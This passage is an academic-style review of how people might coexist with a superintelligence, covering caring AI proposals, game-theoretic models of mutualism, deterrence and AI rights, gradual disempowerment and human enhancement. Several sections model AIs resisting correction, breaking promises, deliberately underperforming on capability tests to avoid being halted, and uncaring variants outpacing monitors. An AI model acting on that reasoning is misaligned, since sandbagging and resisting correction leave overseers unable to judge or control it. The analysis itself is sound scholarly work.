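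Prinzing sets aside how to get a concept like love into a machine, which may be the hardest part. But even a machine that loved people might overrule them. In Prinzing's own example, Abe loves Bea but may decline to give her the house by the sea that she longs for, because he thinks it would be bad for her. Bea can still buy the house herself, but if a superintelligence ran the economy, its refusal might be final. Prinzing answers that autonomy is an important part of well-being, so a loving machine would be strongly averse to imposing its idea of a good life on anyone. But the machine would still decide how much weight to give autonomy against everything else that is good for a person.

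The threat of withdrawal is also less benign than he suggests. He hopes people would quarrel less to stay close to such a useful friend. They would then have a reason to watch their behaviour around it, which is what Sparrow dislikes about the life of a pet.

### Hinton's mothers

At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks led to today's AI, said that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He expects any intelligent agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thinks companies cannot keep such systems submissive, because the systems would be much smarter than people and could control them as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. The only example he could find of a less intelligent party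 controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

According to Egan, Hinton said it was not clear to him how to do this technically. He is more confident that the instincts would last. He argues that a maternal AI would keep its values even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not switch off their maternal instincts to make life easier (Zhao, 2025). But "most" may not be good enough, since one powerful machine that dropped its instincts could do great harm. Hinton also expects a maternal AI to protect people from systems that don't care about them, according to the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*. That protection would work only if the caring machines were strong enough to defeat the others.

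A baby also "controls" its mother only in a limited sense. It can get her up at night by crying, but it does not decide where the family lives or which school it will go to. People in the baby's position would get attention and protection without having much say over their lives. That suits a baby, who has no considered views about how to live. A mother may overrule her four-year-old about bedtime, but if she does the same to her forty-year-old son she wrongs him, even if she is right that he needs more sleep. Children also outgrow their dependence, but people under a superintelligence might never do so.

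Caring for a frail parent may be a better model than a mother caring for her baby. A woman whose father is losing his memory is more capable than he is, but he is still an adult. She should ask what he wants, respect the decisions he made when he was well and let him take some risks. People who had made a machine that outgrew them would be in a position like the father's. Hinton could object that the father doesn't control his daughter as a baby controls its mother. That is true, and it is why relatives and courts can step in when a carer abuses her position, but there might be nobody who could step in if a superintelligence did the same.

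Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN the next day that his framing was wrong. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and she said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to. She still called AI a tool at the same conference a year later (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). If AI remains a tool, people don't need it to be their mother. But Hinton is concerned with AI that is no longer a tool, and Li's reply does not say what people should do then. Her point about dignity still applies, because people could be safe and well fed under a maternal AI and still have very little dignity.

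Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. LeCun wants to build AI systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within hardwired guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans. Both men want to build in concern for people, but Hinton doesn't believe that submission would last.

### Standards for care by a stronger party

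Manzini and colleagues look for the minimum that a relationship with an AI assistant must meet to be appropriate, and they take four values from relationships between people:

- **Benefit:** the relationship need not help every time, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, that counts against it.
- **Flourishing:** the person has room to develop, which may require some friction with others who disagree.
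- **Autonomy:** the person gives valid consent, which requires the capacity to decide, freedom from coercion and enough information.
- **Care:** the stronger party is committed to meeting the other's needs and pays attention to what they are.

Because an AI may only simulate care, its developers also have a duty to care for its users. Manzini and colleagues warn developers not to let users become materially dependent on an assistant unless the developers are adequately committed to those users' needs. They also say developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence, and suggest learning from therapists, who combine friendliness with a certain distance.

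Hinton's maternal AI would do well on benefit and care, and worse on autonomy. It might also go against the advice about distance, since mothers don't usually keep the distance that therapists do. Consent would be a problem for any superintelligence. People can hardly be well informed about an adviser whose reasoning they cannot follow, and someone who accepts the terms of service on the first day cannot foresee what the adviser will be doing in their life twenty years later. Manzini and colleagues call for research on forms of consent that respect users' autonomy over time.

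People might also want to know how an AI treats those weaker than itself before they depend on it. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose a "Shepherd Test" for this, modelled on how people treat animals. They imagine a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often malfunctions and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The household robot earns rewards only for keeping the home clean, safe and efficient. Observers see whether it frees the cleaning robot when that robot gets stuck, or keeps the pet from its charger to save energy, and whether it can justify what it did.

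The test is a useful idea, but its pass mark is strange. It scores an AI from 0 to 1 on four things: using weaker agents for its own goals, controlling them, caring for them without direct benefit to itself, and preserving itself. To pass, the AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, while the threshold for care is only somewhere in a middle range. An AI that looked after weaker agents and never used them would fail. Bouneffouf and colleagues also say that an AI that passes would avoid "domesticating" humans, but nothing in the scoring ensures this. The test would identify a machine that treats others as people treat livestock and pets. People choosing a companion would want low scores for use and control and a high score for care. Even with those scores, a machine that was kind to toy robots might treat people differently, or behave well only while someone was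 watching.

### A marriage to a superintelligence

Cheong tests these ideas with a story. Brad, a rich and lonely novelist in Maine, pays five million dollars in his mid-forties for a superintelligent companion from the company Dotori. The companion, who names herself Amer, has no body, but she organises his days, proofreads his manuscripts and becomes his lover. When Brad is 63, his estranged brother and sister-in-law die in a skiing accident, and after long talks with Amer he adopts their three-year-old son, Christopher. Amer plans the boy's education and later gets a licence to look after him unsupervised. By the time Christopher is twelve, Brad's hands tremble and he is forgetting words. His lawyer tells him to update his will, and he wants to write "Amer" in every blank for a decision-maker.

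Legal recognition would protect three things that matter to Brad. The first is Amer's authority to make medical decisions for Brad if he cannot, and to go on caring for Christopher. Cheong compares this to the case of Karen Thompson, who fought for nearly eight years to become the guardian of her partner, Sharon Kowalski, after a car accident left Kowalski with severe brain injuries. The second is Amer's authority to manage Brad's property and literary legacy. The third is the privacy of their conversations. Christopher's maternal grandparents sue for custody, accusing Brad of psychological abuse, and their lawyers demand the records Amer has kept for 28 years. A spouse can often refuse to testify, but Amer's memory is stored as data on a company's systems.

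Cheong sympathises with Brad but opposes marriage to an AI, even one as reliable as Amer. Marriage joins two families, and Amer has no family. In-laws and friends can notice when something is wrong in a marriage, but the adults who saw the most of what happened in Brad's house were Amer and two neighbours he employed. Still, Brad was alone before he bought Amer, and with her help he raised a child whose friends filled the house, so the story doesn't show simple isolation.

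Cheong also argues that Amer's loyalty means little because she cannot leave, which makes the relationship a subscription. This goes too far if it means that a relationship is real only when both sides can leave, since a toddler has a real relationship with parents he cannot leave. A better objection is that Amer stays because Dotori designed her to suit Brad and he paid for her. Brad can leave in principle, but he would lose the support he relies on every day, and Christopher would lose the only consistent caregiver he has known.

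The most serious problem is Dotori, the company that maintains Amer, controls the updates that shape her personality and could end the service. The relationship may have left Brad better off for decades, but it fails the test of surviving a change in ownership. Legal marriage would not fix that and might give the company more influence over Brad's medical care and Christopher's upbringing.

Cheong would therefore meet each of Brad's needs separately. Powers of attorney, advance directives and trusts could partly secure Amer's role in his care. A contract with Dotori could keep her running while Christopher grows up and give her limited authority to spend money on him. Cheong would not let Amer own property or invest it on her own judgement, since a thousand companions with inheritances might influence markets or elections. Courts could protect her records because they are intimate, whether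 or not she counts as a wife.

Running a companion on home hardware would prevent a company from switching it off, though Cheong notes that the designers' choices would still be built into the model. But even if nobody could take Amer away, she would be making decisions for a sick man and a child, and they would still need another person who knew them and could overrule her.

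## Formal models of whether cooperation would last

A superintelligence that had no concern for people might still treat them well because it needed them, as shops do with customers. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism, and economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars have suggested that people and AI could live together this way. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of how parties with different aims deal with one another, to argue that such an arrangement would not last. He concludes that once AI is far more capable than people, people stay as well off as before only if it cares about them, which is also Hinton's view. His paper is a preprint, so journal reviewers may not have checked it yet.

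### Better off than before, or better off than in a fight

Suppose a company buys the land upstream of a farmer and offers her a contract for some of her fields. If she refuses, the company can divert enough river water to halve her harvest, so she will accept any offer that leaves her better off than that. Both sides may sign willingly and keep the contract for decades, and she may still be poorer than if the company had never come.

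Mohseni builds his argument on this difference. The farmer's no-interaction baseline is her life before the company arrived, and her disagreement point is what she would have if the talks failed. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, whereas mutualism has the stricter requirement that both sides end up above their baselines. For humanity, the baseline is how well off people were before AI.

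The model divides one unit of resources between people and AI. People get a share x, and their well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), which rises with their share, but more and more slowly. Here s measures how much people can get out of the resources they hold. Before AI they had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their baseline well-being is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises s by making people more productive, so they can reach the same well-being with a smaller share. If s is 4, they need a share of only 0.25, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

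The AI's output is its own share of the resources multiplied by its capability, κ, as long as people get the minimum share needed to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If people get less than that, the AI's output is also multiplied by θ, which measures its independence. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all. Its alignment, α, is the weight it gives to people's well-being relative to its own output. At α = 0 it counts only its own output, and at α = 1 it counts only people's well-being.

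### What an AI that doesn't care would pay

Mohseni calls a relationship an exchange mutualism if it would benefit both sides even when the AI doesn't care about people (α = 0). Such an AI gives people resources only to keep its own production going. It produces κ(1 − x) with their cooperation and κθ without it, so it gains from a deal only if their share, x, is below 1 − θ. In the example, people need a share above 0.25 to be better off. If the share that sustains human work is no larger than that, exchange alone can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.75. If θ is 0.6, any share between 0.25 and 0.40 leaves both sides better off. If θ is 0.8, the AI will give up at most 0.20, and people end up at about 0.55, well below the 0.632 they had before.

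This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, κ, because κ multiplies both what the AI produces with people and what it produces without them. A far more capable AI could therefore still be a good partner if it still needed people. Mohseni expects that need to end, because AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the supply chain for computing would remove it.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose that failed talks would leave people with half their former well-being, and that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power because it is more patient, acts faster or can commit itself more firmly. It will then offer them a well-being of about 0.316, half their former level, and they will accept. In the model this can happen even if the AI depends on people completely. When Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values, a deal good for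 both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but an AI that did not care about people at all reached one with them in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges of values he chose and are not probabilities.

People could also protect themselves by being able to do damage. If the AI no longer needed them but they could destroy more than a quarter of its output, it would have a reason to leave them the quarter they need. That would be deterrence rather than mutualism, since the AI would do better without them. The protection would also weaken as the AI's output grew, unless the damage people could do grew as fast.

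### How much the AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, only care mutualism is left, in which the AI gives people resources because it values their well-being. Leaving them a share of 0.25 reduces the AI's own output by 0.25κ and gives people a well-being of 0.632. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if α is above 0.25κ/(0.25κ + 0.632), whatever the method of bargaining. Mohseni's second formula, for an AI with nearly all the bargaining power, gives a higher requirement. The figures below are illustrations computed from his two formulas with s = 4.

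| Capability κ | Minimum α under any bargain | α needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The value of α depends on the units used to measure the AI's output and people's well-being, so no engineer could test an AI and find that its alignment was 0.98. Mohseni relies only on the result that the required α moves towards 1. Even that depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what the unit is worth to people. When he solved the model with this premise, about 42 per cent of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more. Without it, none did, though some care was still often necessary.

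### Promises, copies and bottlenecks

Cooperation could fail during the transition from an AI that needs people to one that doesn't. Suppose people can still halt AI development now and know that the AI will be much stronger later. The AI may promise them a fair share of the later gains, but they have reason to doubt this because it could break the promise once it was stronger. They may then halt development, even though both sides would have done better if it had continued and the AI had kept its promise.

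In a numerical example, Mohseni varied how independent the later AI would be and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI didn't care about people, people made this kind of wasteful halt in 65 per cent of cases. When it cared more, with α at 0.8, they did so in 86 per cent, because the AI had already given them more to lose. The problem disappeared only when α was very close to 1. A device that bound the AI to future terms would also solve it, but people would have to build the device while they could still halt, and it would have to keep working against an AI that might later become smart enough to get around it.

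People might also not know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by deliberately doing badly on tests, provided that hiding its ability has little downside and highly capable AIs are not too common. In the model this is true of aligned systems too, so finding that an AI had done this would not show that its goals were bad. Mohseni therefore advises against any rule that halts AI for capability alone.

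The models so far treat the AI as a single party, but developers constantly copy, modify and retire their systems. Suppose that variants which keep more resources spread faster. A caring variant that leaves people a quarter of its resources then spreads more slowly than an uncaring one that leaves them nothing, unless the uncaring variant loses on average at least a quarter of its resources when monitors catch it, its developer retires it or its customers leave. If monitors catch it 80 per cent of the time and take half its resources, it loses 40 per cent on average and dies out. If they catch it 40 per cent of the time, it loses 20 per cent on average and takes over. AI monitors drawn from the same population become less reliable as uncaring variants spread among them. Even if the monitors initially caught 80 per cent of uncaring variants, those variants would take over once they made up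 more than about 38 per cent of the population.

It is an open question whether variants that keep more for themselves spread faster. Developers choose which systems to copy, much as breeders choose dogs, and customers may prefer the generous ones. Mohseni counts such choices as sanctions, so his result allows for them, but they only work if someone can tell the variants apart.

Humanity is made up of many groups, and if several of them can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. The AI's dependence on humans protects only the people it can't replace. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control the computing that the AI depends on. They stay above their baseline without any care from the AI until θ is about 0.92, while everyone else already needs an α of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. But the example assumes, and doesn't show,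 that everyone else would have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Mohseni reports that without those two assumptions they would need no alignment when θ is 0.5.

### Objections to the model

The usual reason to expect that people will stay useful is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because she can't bill clients for an hour she spends typing. The economics writer Noah Smith argues similarly that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people would add something, while mutualism requires that what they add be worth more than the share they need. The secretary's typing could be worth paying for without being worth a living wage. Competition among AIs for human workers would raise wages, but not above the value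 of the work. Smith himself allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people and use the energy for AI.

With enough growth, supporting people might take very little of an AI's resources. Mohseni agrees, but says that an AI that doesn't care about people would still have no reason to support them. Growth does help if the AI cares a little. If s rose in step with κ from the first row of the table, the requirement in the last column would stay at 0.40 however capable the AI became. Mohseni doubts that s would keep pace, because people will always need some land, food and energy, whereas an open-ended goal can use any amount.

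An AI whose goals could be satisfied is a more serious problem for his argument, as he largely concedes. Such an AI would have little reason to harm people who wanted only to consume. It might also be able to get everything it wanted without touching what people have. Mutualism would then end, and people would live much as they did before AI. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with any goal has some reason to resist correction. When people value control as much as consumption, and the AI has fully met its goal and has nearly all the bargaining power, Mohseni's formula requires an α of about 0.17 if the probability that they would correct it is 0.1, and 0.64 if the probability is 0.9, so the AI has to care more to accept more effective oversight.

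Biology seems to offer examples of very unequal partners that have stayed together. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, have lasted even though most of their genes moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which put the host in control. People have lived with domestic animals for thousands of years. Mohseni thinks such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. When the need ends, the weaker partner may disappear. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If AI were the stronger partner and controlled human reproduction, people would be in the position of livestock or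 pets, which Sparrow objects to.

The horses also illustrate the other half of Mohseni's thesis. Americans still keep many horses, often because they enjoy riding them or are fond of them. Care kept some horses alive after exchange no longer did, but their owners decided how many there would be and how they would live.

### A selfish superintelligence that trades or taxes

Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) is more hopeful. He assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants a resource people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. He then asks when it would take everything, weakening people's position in the model one step at a time.

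If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the machine buys its zinc instead of stealing it. If the machine is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival, so the machine takes less to keep them. If people have no rival to turn to, a patient machine still benefits from leaving them a reason to produce next year. Suppose taking everything yields 10 units this year and 2 a year afterwards, because people stop bothering to produce, while a tax yields 6 every year. The machine then prefers the tax as long as it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that designing AI to care only about the short term could backfire.

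Thompson's last case is a strong machine that gets only one chance to take from people. People can produce just enough for themselves, which leaves the machine almost nothing to steal, and it may then pay in advance for zinc they have not yet made. He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the machine is impatient.

This conflicts with Mohseni less than it seems to, because Thompson asks whether people would escape catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they would be as well off as before. The relationship in Thompson's model could be very stable, but it would not be healthy, because the people who pay the tax lose from it every year and have no say in it. Thompson grants that his argument would apply in much the same way to a slave owner who feeds his slaves well.

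Thompson's model also assumes that people will keep producing something the machine wants, which he defends with comparative advantage. This is the model's weakest assumption, because a patient machine has the most reason to invest in equipment that would replace people. He considers a superintelligence that has no use for human resources but harms people as a side effect, say through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer.

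### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could make trade more attractive than conflict. They model humanity and a misaligned AI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so they fight, although both would have preferred peace.

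They argue that present law makes the problem worse because an AI is its maker's property. The company can delete or retrain it at will, so the AI has little to lose by resisting, and threats of punishment do not deter it. A right not to be switched off would not help much, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI grew stronger. A treaty not to fight would also fail, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

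Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. An AI could then trade a new vaccine for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce small bargains of this kind, and each one leaves both sides a little richer. Over the years, the expected gains from trade would exceed what either side could seize by attacking. Fines could also deter an AI that had property to lose.

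They assumed the numbers in their first game, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes one with two stable outcomes, peace and mutual attack, in which much depends on what each side expects of the other. It also shows that conflict is the only stable outcome if the AI would gain at least as much by betrayal as by cooperation. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is more optimistic about repeated cooperation in principle, but finds that present AI development does not meet the conditions for it. For instance, developers can't read an AI's goals, and an AI has no way to deal with people who break their word.

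The larger limitation for living with a superintelligence, which Salib and Goldstein state themselves, is that their proposal covers AIs of roughly human ability, with wide margins either way, and sets aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity. They think comparative advantage could keep some superintelligences out of the group that could overpower us for a long time. Mohseni replies that the gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as the AI stops needing them, and that property rights are worth respecting only while trade is worth more than taking. After that, any legal protection for people would need an enforcer, and people would depend on the enforcer's goals. Trade could even hasten the change, since an AI could spend its earnings on becoming less dependent on people. Salib and Goldstein consider whether AIs would use contracts to gain power, and judge this less likely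 than it seems.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose their position without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work to run. A cup of coffee reaches a customer because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer can pay because she earns a wage too. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere.

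Companies that kept people in charge would lose out to companies that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and firms could use their new wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed the change. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In both cases humanity as a whole loses influence, which is different from the loss of judgement that can occur in a single user's conversations with a chatbot.

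Pensioners do no paid work yet keep their income and their vote, but they live in states that still need most other adults. Countries rich in oil may be a better comparison. Mohseni cites research that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped create them if they are already strong enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed people, the process could stop partway.

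Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment, which the two-party models leave out. People could be above Mohseni's baseline, well fed and at peace, and still have lost control of their future. Many could no longer refuse or leave, because they would have no way to live outside the system.

### What the results depend on

Mohseni's formulas follow from his set-up, but he assumes rather than proves that more capable AI will need people less, will be harder for them to hurt in proportion to its output and will have more bargaining power. The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, and the result about variants assumes that greedier ones spread faster. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, reaches more hopeful conclusions mainly because people in these models still have something to sell or withhold. The models therefore disagree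 more about how long AI will need people than about bargaining.

Researchers could start measuring now how much of the work of making chips, generating power and repairing data centres still requires people, and how long an AI service would run if the staff stayed at home. Governments already track labour's share of national income, which would show whether money was still flowing to workers. Safety teams can also build a misaligned system on purpose to estimate how often monitors catch one. Salib and Goldstein describe such a test, in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude with unwanted goals to see whether it would hide them. However, monitors might catch a system cleverer than its examiners far less often than they catch today's models. And nobody can yet observe whether an AI's demand for resources would ever level off, because no AI has controlled enough of them.

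## Arguments about whether augmentation changes what it means to be human

If the danger is that machines would be much more capable than people, one remedy is to make people more capable too, as Yudkowsky would like. A common objection is that people who changed that much would no longer be human, which can mean several things.

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a hypothetical clinic in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. It sells Human Calculator, for extraordinary mathematical ability, and Zen Garden, for the meditative states of a Zen master. It may soon sell Merge, a series of enhancements that would augment all of a customer's mental functions and transfer them to the cloud over five years. If a married woman bought Merge, her husband might wonder whether the person who came home was still his wife, was still human, and still had what made her life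 good.

Whether someone is still human, whether she is still the same person, and whether she still enjoys her old relationships can have different answers. An accident that destroyed all of a woman's memories would leave a living human being who, on some theories, was somebody else. A digital copy that remembered her childhood might be her without being human. After augmentation, she might still be human and the same person but no longer enjoy her friends' company because they talked so slowly.

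Whether augmented people would still belong to the human species is the easiest question. Biologists usually define a species by common descent or by which animals can breed with each other, and a brain implant affects neither. Inherited gene edits might, over many generations, produce a population that could no longer have children with other people. A mind without a body would be a clearer break, and The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* classes such minds as a new species of "digital posthumans". But classifying someone as another species wouldn't settle how to treat them. Discovering that a voter was a Neanderthal, for example, would be no reason to take away their vote.

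### Giftedness, authorship and equal rights

The best-known arguments against enhancement are about value. Most date from the early 2000s and concern genes and drugs, so they need some adjustment to apply to brain implants.

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the philosopher Michael Sandel objects mainly to the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks parents who select their child's talents are trying to master something they should accept as a gift. He also thinks people share their good fortune partly because they know their talents are a matter of luck. If the successful had bought their talents, they could take full credit for them and blame everyone else for not buying any. Sandel accepts medicine because healing a sick child lets her natural abilities develop. He sees the similarity between enhancement and drilling children in tennis or violin as a reason to worry about pushy parenting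 rather than a reason to accept enhancement.

Sandel's point about luck applies well to implants, but his point about attitude applies less well. The translator may buy Merge because she fears losing her job to a machine, not because she wants mastery. A bad motive also doesn't show that the result is bad, since a child whose parents wanted too much control can still have a good life.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas argues that a woman whose parents designed her genes might be unable to see herself as the author of her own life. A daughter can grow up to reject her parents' religion or their plans for her career, but she can't undo their choice of her genes. She is also permanently unequal to her parents, because they chose her genes and she can never choose theirs. Habermas accepts genetic changes that prevent serious disease, since parents can safely assume the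 child would agree.

This argument applies to parents who plan to augment their children, but not to an adult who chooses an implant for herself. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang wants to delay having children until Neuralink or similar technology can augment their intelligence. A surgeon might be able to remove a child's implant later, but a brain that had developed with the device might do badly without it. Habermas's worry also applies to adults if the manufacturer can update the device, because someone else could then keep changing how the translator thinks for as long as she lives.

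Francis Fukuyama makes the political argument in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on something all people share beneath their differences in class, colour and talent, which he calls Factor X. He thinks it is a combination of traits, including reason and language, rather than any single one. If technology changed the combination in some people, they might claim more rights than the rest. Thomas Jefferson wrote that nobody is born with a saddle on his back for others to ride, and Fukuyama fears that biotechnology could make this false.

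### Whether human nature can be a standard

In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Bostrom answers Habermas, Fukuyama and the bioethicist Leon Kass, who, like Sandel, wanted people to respect what nature has given them. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as the moral status that entitles someone to basic respect from dignity as an excellence or nobility that people have to different degrees. He argues that posthumans, people whose abilities go far beyond the present human range, could have dignity in both senses without taking it from anyone else, just as men kept their moral status when women gained equal rights.

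Bostrom responds to Kass that nature's gifts include cancer and dementia, and that people are right to refuse them. This response has less force against Sandel, who accepts medicine. Bostrom also argues, against Habermas, that a woman whose parents chose her genes has as much choice about her life as one whose genes came together by chance. If her parents gave her better health and a better memory, she may have more choice.

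Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama is less convincing. He argues that people of very different abilities already live under the same laws, so greater differences need not lead to oppression. But those laws developed among people who could hurt one another, and a few people with the abilities of a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from the rest. Bostrom shows that enhanced people could respect everyone else's rights, but he doesn't explain what would make them do so.

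Allen Buchanan questions whether human nature can settle such disputes. In *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009), he observes that human nature includes cruelty and hostility to outsiders as well as kindness, so the fact that a trait is natural doesn't show that people should keep it. They need some other reason to prefer kindness to cruelty, and once they have it, the appeal to nature adds nothing. Buchanan does think facts about human nature matter in practice, because human traits depend on one another. A drug that made people less aggressive, for example, might also make them less willing to stand up to a bully. That is a reason to test the drug carefully, but it doesn't show that changing human nature is wrong.

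Buchanan also answers Fukuyama's worry about rights. He thinks equal moral status depends on reaching a threshold, such as being able to give and respond to reasons. A brilliant physicist has no stronger right to life than her cleaner, because both have reached it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has replied that there might be a higher threshold that people cannot recognise, just as mice cannot recognise the one that separates them from us. Nobody can rule this out, and the possibility applies to a conscious superintelligence as much as to an enhanced person. But it doesn't give enhanced people a reason to claim higher status now, since they would first have to explain what the new threshold is.

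### Agar's limit

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar accepts moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement. He calls an enhancement moderate if it raises an ability to a level within or close to the current human range, and radical if it goes far beyond that. A pill that let the translator learn languages as fast as the best human learners would be moderate, while a device that let her understand every language at once would be radical.

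Agar thinks much of what people value depends on human limits. Spectators care about a marathon because they know what it is like to run out of breath. Someone who changed radically might lose interest in the people and activities she now loves. She might gain other pleasures, but she can't weigh them properly in advance because she has never had them.

One objection is that children are in the same position. A six-year-old can't appreciate most adult pleasures, yet growing up isn't a tragedy. But a child grows up alongside her friends and joins adults who welcome her. If the translator changed alone, she would leave everyone behind, which is the problem Aristotle saw in wishing that a friend would become a god. So the loss would depend partly on how quickly she changed and on whether her husband and friends changed with her. Agar's limit could also rise over time. If each generation were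 slightly more capable than the last, moderate steps could add up to a radical change, unless "what people can already reach" were defined by a fixed year, such as 2014.

Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement creates a problem for anyone who wants augmentation to protect people from AI. Moderate enhancement would keep most of what people value, but only radical enhancement could close the gap with a superintelligence, because people would still be far behind it even if everyone were as clever as the cleverest people today.

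Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks talk of a gap already concedes too much. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks the word "superhuman" makes people forget what they care about in being human, and says it encourages them to devalue human autonomy.

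Vallor is right that a machine can outperform people at every task without being a better version of a person. By the same reasoning, Human Calculator would make the translator better at arithmetic but not more human. Musk made a similar concession when he told The Economist that in a few years there won't be anything AI can't do better than people, "apart from being human, perhaps" (reported in Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years*, 2026). But Vallor's objection does not make the gap in performance less dangerous. A machine that lacked every quality she values could still take people's jobs or overrule their decisions. She is also surer that today's AI has no inner life than Turner and Schneider are, who say it is unclear whether AI can be conscious.

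### Where a mind ends

All these arguments assume a boundary between a person and her tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that the boundary is not always at the skull.

Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If a process would count as thinking inside the head, they see no reason to exclude it because it happens outside.

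Clark and Chalmers don't count every reference book as part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he has it with him constantly, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds without checking. He also wrote the information there himself after accepting it as true, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

Clark argues that people have always augmented themselves, and he calls them natural-born cyborgs. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he extends the idea to systems such as ChatGPT. He sees the fear that these systems will weaken human minds as a new version of Plato's worry about writing, and he thinks people can combine their own abilities with the new tools as they did with older ones. But he says people will have to become much better at judging when to trust a tool's output.

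That advice is sensible, but it shows how a chatbot differs from Otto's notebook. The notebook contains only what he put there, so he can reasonably trust it automatically. A chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen, some of them false, and its maker can change how it answers. If she checks each answer, the chatbot is more like an adviser than a memory. Trusting it automatically brings it closer to being part of her mind, but also lets other people help decide what she believes. The difference would be greater with a superintelligence, because she could seldom check its answers.

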